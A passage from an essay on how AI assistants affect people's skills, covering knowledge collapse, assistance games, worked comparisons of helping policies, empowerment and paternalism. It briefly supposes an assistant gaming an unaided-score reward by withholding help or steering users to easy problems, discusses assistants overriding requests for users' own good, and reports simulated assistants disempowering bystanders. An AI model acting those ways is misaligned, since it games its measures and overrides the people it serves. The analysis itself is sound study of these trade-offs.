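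The model also keeps the AI's ability fixed. In the worked case, a large enough improvement in that ability would end the steady-state loss. But the AI in the model never fails outright. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that making an unreliable AI more capable can lower people's output even when they lose no skill.

Suppose a clerk has to complete a ten-page application by noon. Her assistant drafts two pages, but one time in ten it produces nothing usable and she finds out too late to fix it. She writes the other eight pages herself, so on average she submits 9.8 pages. A better assistant drafts eight pages but fails just as often. She now writes only two, and her average falls to 9.2. She may be happy with this because it saves her a lot of work, but the people waiting for the application get less.

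Aouad and colleagues find that this happens only under certain conditions, which depend on how quickly extra effort stops adding to the result. Even so, a fall in output after people start using AI may come from lost skill, or from people sensibly making less effort because the assistant usually works. More practice would help only if the cause is lost skill.

### Costs that fall on other people

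Caosun and Aral's well-informed worker avoids the trap because all the harm from her choice falls on her. But other people may also depend on what she learns. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which everyone's effort to learn adds to their shared knowledge.

In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how shares and bonds work and specific knowledge of her own situation, such as how much risk she can bear. People usually acquire both at once, by studying and thinking about their choices. They do this mainly for their own benefit, but some of the general knowledge they produce reaches everyone else.

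An AI agent that recommends a portfolio for this particular investor removes much of her reason to study. She gains by making a good decision with less effort, but she also contributes less to the common stock of knowledge, which has to be renewed as the world changes. People need general knowledge to make sense of their own situations, so as the stock shrinks, studying becomes less useful and they study even less.

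If people cut their effort sharply when AI gives good advice, and the advice is accurate enough, the community can end up with no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, but beyond that it can make them worse off, so they consider deliberately making the AI's recommendations less precise. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help, so they seem a more attractive remedy.

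The worked case can roughly illustrate such losses to others if ω is now the value of the worker's skill to other people, who learn from her or rely on what she has written. She ignores this value and hands over an eighth of her work, because that is best for her. If ω is above one sixth, the others lose more than she gains. If everyone does the same, they could all end up worse off, even though each of them was fully informed and judged their own interests correctly.

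Something like this may have happened at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Catrinescu's figures, it received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but only 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and sped up after they appeared. Programmers who ask a chatbot may well get a faster answer, but other people can't find that answer later. But fewer questions needn't mean less knowledge, since many of the missing ones may have been repeats and programmers may now share what they learn in other ways.

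Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for treating everyone as identical. In their model, each person lives for one period and makes an effort only to improve their own decisions. Robbins points out that real communities also contain older experts whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge, much as grandmothers in many societies help to raise and teach children. Good AI advice gives these experts no reason to stop. Even a few of them would keep adding some knowledge, so the community could never end up with none.

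Robbins is probably right about the end point. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves find that knowledge doesn't fall to zero if some of it comes from a source other than human effort, such as data generated by AI. But a small inflow of knowledge may maintain only a small stock, and people who ignore how their learning benefits others would still learn less than is best for everyone. The experts will also need successors, who will need enough practice and somebody willing to pay for it.

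## How a value learner should weigh skill against task success

How much skill people keep depends partly on how the assistant behaves. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, the assistant can write it, explain how to build it, or suggest that she try first. The best choice depends on whether she wants only this formula or also wants to learn to write others. Most people don't say which they want, so a value learner has to infer it from their behaviour and feedback.

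### The assistance game

The standard mathematical description of this problem is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines for a person and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, x, and each chooses an action. They then receive the same reward, R(x, a, b; θ), where a is the person's action, b is the robot's, and θ describes what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share the same reward, the robot does best by learning what she wants and helping her get it.

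A robot that shares a person's reward should help her get what she wants, rather than want the same things for itself. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee. The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot. Making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to show it how, so she may do better to slow down and explain the steps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she makes two paperclips, as she would if she were alone, a robot that assumes she is considering only her own two items learns that she prefers paperclips but not by how much. Because she may strongly prefer them, it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If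 she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

Someone who wants to stay good at spreadsheets could write an occasional formula by hand, even when asking the assistant would be quicker, and a well-designed assistant would take this as a sign that she values the practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) develops this idea for robots that treat people's actions as deliberate hints, and solves the resulting game exactly for problems in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. A single formula wouldn't resolve much, though, since she might have written it because she values the skill or because the assistant was slow.

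Researchers have also worked mostly on small versions of the game. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving larger versions, a few earlier studies used about ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. A person's attitude to her own abilities is much harder to represent than goals like these.

### A skill that neither of them can see

The user's skill fits awkwardly into the assistance game. The assistant's help changes that skill, so it can't be part of θ, which stays fixed, and must be part of the state of the world. But the game assumes that both players can see that state, and skill may be hidden from both. While the assistant is helping, they see only what they produce together, and people often don't notice that they are getting worse at a task.

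The assistant must therefore estimate both the user's current skill, S, and the value she places on it, ω, which does belong in θ. A rating she gives at the moment of help is little use for estimating either, because five stars for a formula mainly shows that the formula worked.

The assistant may learn more about her skill from her requests. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who asked for the full answer to an extra tenth of the practice problems had 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. They chose how often to ask, so asking may not have caused the lower scores. But an assistant that only needs to predict S can use the pattern whatever its cause.

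### Two ways to help

Suppose the assistant can follow one of two policies. Under policy A, it does the whole task on request. Under policy B, it has the user do the main step herself, then corrects and finishes the work. After some years under A, a task is worth 130 with the assistant and 80 without it. After the same time under B, the values are 120 and 100.

B is 10 points worse whenever the assistant is available and 20 points better whenever it isn't. It also leaves the user with 20 more points of skill, each worth ω to her. B's advantage per task is therefore

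−10p + 20(1 − p) + 20ω

where p is the assistant's availability. The table shows the average output under each policy, and two ways in which B could still be better. Either the user places enough separate value on the skill, or her faded skill lowers what she and the assistant produce together under A.

| Availability (p) | Average under A | Average under B | ω above which B is better | Or fall in A's assisted value |
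|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 105 | 110 | B is already better | B is already better |
| 0.90 | 125 | 118 | 0.35 | 7.8 |
| 0.98 | 129 | 119.6 | 0.47 | 9.6 |
| 1.00 | 130 | 120 | 0.50 | 10 |

Users rate A higher at the moment of help in every row, because they are comparing work worth 130 with work worth 120. An assistant that learned only from those ratings would choose A even at an availability of 0.5, where it is the worse policy. These numbers describe the user's long-run performance. In the first few months, her unaided performance under A is still close to 100, so A would look even better.

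When the assistant is almost always available, the need for a fallback hardly matters. Raising p from 0.98 to 1 raises the ω required for B only from 0.47 to 0.50. The choice between the policies then depends on whether the user needs the skill to check and direct the assistant, and whether she values it for other reasons, such as independence from the company that runs the assistant.

An ω of 0.47 is fairly high. It means the user would give up 9.4 points on every task to keep 20 points of skill. That loss is about 7% of her output, or nearly three hours of a 40-hour week. Few people would give up that much to keep their skill at long division, but a novelist might do so to keep writing well.

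Weaker checking would also have to do a lot of harm to favor B by itself. If the assistant gets one task in twenty wrong and the user's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, each missed error would have to do 640 points of damage, nearly five times the value of the task, to lower A's assisted value by 9.6 points. But the two reasons add together, so if weaker checking lowers A's assisted value by 5 points, an ω above 0.225 is enough to favor B.

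### What people's choices reveal

An assistant could offer both policies and see which one people pick. If a well-informed user picks A at an availability of 0.98, her ω is probably below 0.47. But a user who hasn't noticed that A erodes her skill thinks she is choosing between 130 and 120 with no difference in skill. She will pick A whatever her ω is, so her choice can't be used to estimate it.

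More data of this kind would make the problem worse. Suppose half of an assistant's users have an ω of 0.2 and half have 0.8. If they all understand the effect on their skill, those at 0.2 pick A and those at 0.8 pick B. If none of them understand it, everybody picks A. An assistant that assumes its users are well informed would then become more and more confident that nobody values the skill, and it would be wrong about half of them.

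Impatience causes a similar confusion. Suppose A's extra output begins at once and the skill disappears after two years. Someone who counts every year equally picks B if her ω is above 0.47. Someone who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 picks B only if her ω is above 0.58, and someone with a one-year planning horizon only if it is above 3.6. A person who picks A may therefore care little about the skill, or she may care a great deal but be impatient. The assistant also has to decide whether her impatience is a preference it should respect or a habit she would like help with.

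A person's preferences may also change after they lose the skill. Suppose a woman's ω for drawing is 0.6 while she can draw, and falls to 0.1 after a few years of having AI make her pictures. Policy B was better for her by 2.6 points a task on her old values, and policy A is better by 7.4 on her new ones. The assistance game can't represent this change because it keeps θ fixed. If the assistant judges its work by her new values, it will favor policy A because of a preference that policy A produced. But her old values don't automatically deserve more weight, because people also outgrow their interests. An assistant could at least avoid counting a preference as evidence for a policy when the policy may have caused it.

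### Asking people, now and later

An assistant that is unsure of someone's ω can ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that her ω is 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is 0.8. The average is 0.44, so without asking it should choose A. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can switch to B when her ω is 0.8, which makes her better off by 6.6 points a task. Asking therefore gains 2.64 points a task on average, or 264 points over a hundred tasks, which easily justifies a question that takes a minute.

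An assistant that asks a worker whether she wants to keep a skill should tell her what she would have to give up. For example, it could ask whether she would give up about three hours' worth of output a week to stay able to do the task alone. Nearly everyone will say yes if asked only whether they would like to stay good at their job, because that question doesn't require them to give up anything. The question should also include the assistant's estimate of how much skill she stands to lose, since she may have no idea.

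OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. In one of its examples, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. An assistant could treat skill the same way, by saying it has assumed she wants the finished formula rather than practice writing it. This takes less of her time than a question, though she may not read it.

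Later regret is useful because people are judging from experience, but it depends partly on luck. Two people may let the same skill fade and take the same risk, yet only the one whose assistant fails before a job interview will regret it. People may also fail to regret a skill they never formed, because they don't know what they are missing. And regret comes too late to help the person who feels it, unless she can relearn the skill. Her regret is more useful to others. For example, a company could ask people who have relied on its assistant for two years whether they wish they had kept in practice, and tell new users how many said yes.

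### Rewarding an assistant for unaided scores

A withdrawal test measures S far more directly than choices or regrets do. An assistant could run a small one by occasionally asking the user to try a task alone before it helps. The test takes time and can't reveal ω, but it would show both the user and the assistant how her skill is changing.

Training the assistant to raise those scores could go wrong, as an additional policy, C, illustrates. Under C, the assistant gives only vague hints, and a task is worth 105 with the assistant and 104 without it. The last column of the table includes the separate value of the skill for a user whose ω is 0.5.

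| Policy | With the assistant | Without it | Average at p = 0.98 | Total with ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the task | 130 | 80 | 129.0 | 169.0 |
| B: leaves her the main step | 120 | 100 | 119.6 | 169.6 |
| C: gives vague hints | 105 | 104 | 105.0 | 157.0 |

C ranks first on unaided scores, even though it is by far the worst for this user. It provides 15 fewer points of assisted value than B and only 4 more points of skill, which would be worthwhile only if her ω were above about 3.7. A system that learned from unaided scores alone would learn to withhold useful help.

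Rewarding a mixture of the two scores works if the mixture is about right. Among these three policies, the assistant would choose A if unaided performance made up less than a third of the reward, C if it made up more than about four fifths, and B in between. The right share depends on p and ω, so the test doesn't replace finding out what the user values. The assistant might also find ways to raise the unaided score without making anyone more skilled, such as steering people towards easy problems just before a test.

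Maier and colleagues tried something similar on users. In one version of their experiment, a correct practice answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no AI or only asked for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. These participants sought help on about a quarter fewer problems than people with the same assistant and ordinary scoring, but they did no better afterwards on unaided problems, solving 58% compared with the other group's 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment changed the users' incentives rather than the assistant's, but it shows that reducing AI use doesn't necessarily preserve skill.

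### Rules an assistant could follow

The simplest rule is to set ω to zero, so that skill counts only when it affects the work. The company then needs to know how often the assistant is available and how well people check it, both of which it can measure. At an availability of 0.98, A is the better choice under this rule unless weaker checking loses at least 9.6 points. That seems right for formatting references, but it is wrong for anyone who took up a task partly to become good at it, such as a retired engineer learning Italian.

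Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, sets a broader rule. It accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs a short program may not want to learn programming, but the situation is different if she has told Claude that she wants to get better at it. The constitution also asks Claude to consider people's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request, and warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

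OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this value as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with the user when she might not endorse her own request on reflection. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always behave as the Model Spec describes.

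The endorsement rule amounts to using the ω that the user would report if she were well informed and had thought about it. This rule is sensible, and it is the only one of these that takes account of everything she cares about. However, most people have never thought about it, so the assistant has to predict what they would conclude if they did. A developer that earns more when people rely on its assistant has a motive to predict that they would approve. Their conclusions may also depend on how the assistant frames the subject. Someone who has just read about the Polish endoscopists may value her skills more than someone who has just read about calculators.

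The rule also gives little guidance when a person's aims conflict. A tired student who wants to finish her homework and pass the exam would endorse parts of both A and B. In a general criticism of the revised Model Spec, thezvi complains that several considerations already support the answers in many of its new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Another approach is to set a minimum level of unaided skill for tasks that the person chooses. A doctor might decide that her unaided performance must stay at 90 or higher, and let the assistant help as much as it can within that limit. Policy A would break her rule, while B would satisfy it but lower her average performance more than necessary. If using each policy half the time gave results halfway between them, she would score 125 with the assistant and 90 without it. At an availability of 0.98, that averages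 4.7 points a task more than B.

A minimum is easier to state than an ω, and a withdrawal test can check whether it is met. It also suits jobs in which somebody else depends on the skill, since an employer or a professional body can set the level. But if the minimum is 90, a score of 89 counts as a failure and 91 counts as no better than 90. People may also set the minimum too high because they haven't thought about how much task success they would give up to meet it, so the assistant should tell them.

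### Empowerment

Some researchers want assistants to help people without having to work out their goals at all. They propose increasing a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions influence what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define a version of it as

E(x; π) = I(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ ; xₙ | x₀ = x)

Here x is the current state of the world, π is the assistant's policy, a₀ to aₙ₋₁ are the person's next n actions, and xₙ is the state after them. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about xₙ. Suppose she picks at random from four doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one room out of four. If a helpful robot carries her to the same room whichever door she picks, her empowerment is zero.

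This version, called effective empowerment, depends on how she actually behaves. If she always takes the same door, her effective empowerment is zero even when the other three are open. The original definition avoids this by taking the maximum over all the ways she could act. Neither version accounts for what is behind the doors, so three doors that open onto cupboards count as much as three that open onto gardens.

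The effect of skill on empowerment depends on whether we count a person's power with or without the AI. Suppose that under policy A she could do any of 16 jobs with the assistant and 2 without it, while under B she could do 8 with it and 4 without it. If she picks at random and each job has a different result, A gives her 4 bits of empowerment with the assistant and 1 bit without it, and B gives her 3 and 2. Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment with the assistant's policy in place, which favours A, and on that definition a person who can do nothing alone may still score very highly. Calculating it without the assistant favours B. Weighting the two figures by the assistant's availability, with p = 0.98, gives 3.94 bits for A and 2.98 for B, so A is again ahead unless unaided power has extra value. We therefore still need something like ω when we use empowerment.

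An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower someone else. Yang and colleagues simulated small grids in which a user and a bystander walked towards changing goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and compared it to a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the reference did in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the results depended strongly on the goal the researchers gave the assistant.

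These percentages come from simulated grids with simulated people who never adapted to the assistant, so they don't measure how often this happens in offices. But the mechanism is familiar. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. Helping one person can also harm other people's skills. If a senior lawyer has AI write the first drafts that her trainees used to write, she gets more done and loses little, because she learned to draft years ago. Her trainees lose their practice, and an assistant that considers only her ratings, her reflective wishes or her empowerment won't account for their loss.

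### The charge of paternalism

Any rule that can favour B is open to the objection that an assistant has no business looking after people's skills. If a woman asks for a formula and gets a lesson instead, a company's software is overriding her request for her own good. Anthropic's constitution also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and says that if a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do what the user asks.

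The objection is strong against an assistant that refuses, but much weaker against one that tells the user something she doesn't know. A fully informed worker never ends up worse off by her own standards, and an assistant can help inform her. If she learns that her unaided performance has fallen from 100 to 80 and still wants the formula, the assistant has no mistake left to correct. Any remaining disagreement would be about what matters in her life, which is for her to decide.

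An assistant that always does exactly what people ask still influences them. Policy A changes what the user will be able to do in two years, just as B does, and she may not have agreed to that either. This doesn't justify imposing B, but it is a reason to make the choice visible to her.

The difficult cases are those in which someone has asked for opposite things. Suppose a student tells the assistant on Monday not to give her any answers before Friday's exam, then demands one on Thursday night. The assistant could remind her of her earlier request and, if she insists, give her the answer. That respects her present decision, though by Saturday she may wish the assistant had refused. If she had asked on Monday for a restriction she couldn't lift, refusing would be easier to defend.

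Limits that protect other people aren't paternalistic. An airline that makes its pilots practise flying by hand does so for the passengers. Limits on children are also different, since a ten-year-old can't yet judge which skills she will want. The trial by Bastani and colleagues included a restricted tutor that gave guidance instead of full answers. Maier and colleagues report that this prevented the loss that came with the unrestricted chatbot but didn't raise scores above those of pupils who had no AI. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that some users get around the restrictions.

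### Making the trade-off smaller

If an assistant can preserve skill without giving less help, the choice between A and B becomes less important. The best evidence that this may be possible comes from an experiment on 704 British adults in August 2026, in which Maier and colleagues gave some participants a note after each practice problem. Each note described how much of the work the person had handed over and suggested something to notice in their understanding of the next problems. It didn't tell them how much help to ask for, and they could still get the full answer whenever they wanted it.

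People who received the notes did about as well on the unaided problems as people who had practised alone. While they had the assistant, they also did no worse than people who had it without the notes, solving 79% of the practice problems compared with 77%.

The notes seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with the notes (38%) as without (39%). But those who had just asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with the notes, compared with 70% without. The notes didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores, so it is unclear whether people understood their skill better or simply felt prompted to try.

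The evidence that the notes raised unaided scores is fairly weak, and the unaided problems came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether any benefit lasts. People who had the assistant but no notes hadn't clearly lost any skill, so the experiment can't show that notes would prevent a large loss. People who get a note after every task at work may also soon stop reading the notes.

Maier and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could do this occasionally. After solving a student's fifth calculus problem of the week, for example, an assistant could point out which step it keeps doing for her and offer some practice on that step alone. Suppose adding such reminders to policy A gave 128 points with the assistant and 95 without it. At an availability of 0.98, the new policy would be better than A for anyone whose ω was above 0.11, whereas B required an ω above 0.47. An assistant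 could then give the reminders by default, because someone who placed no separate value on her skill would lose less than two points a task with them, while someone whose ω was 0.8 would lose about ten without them.
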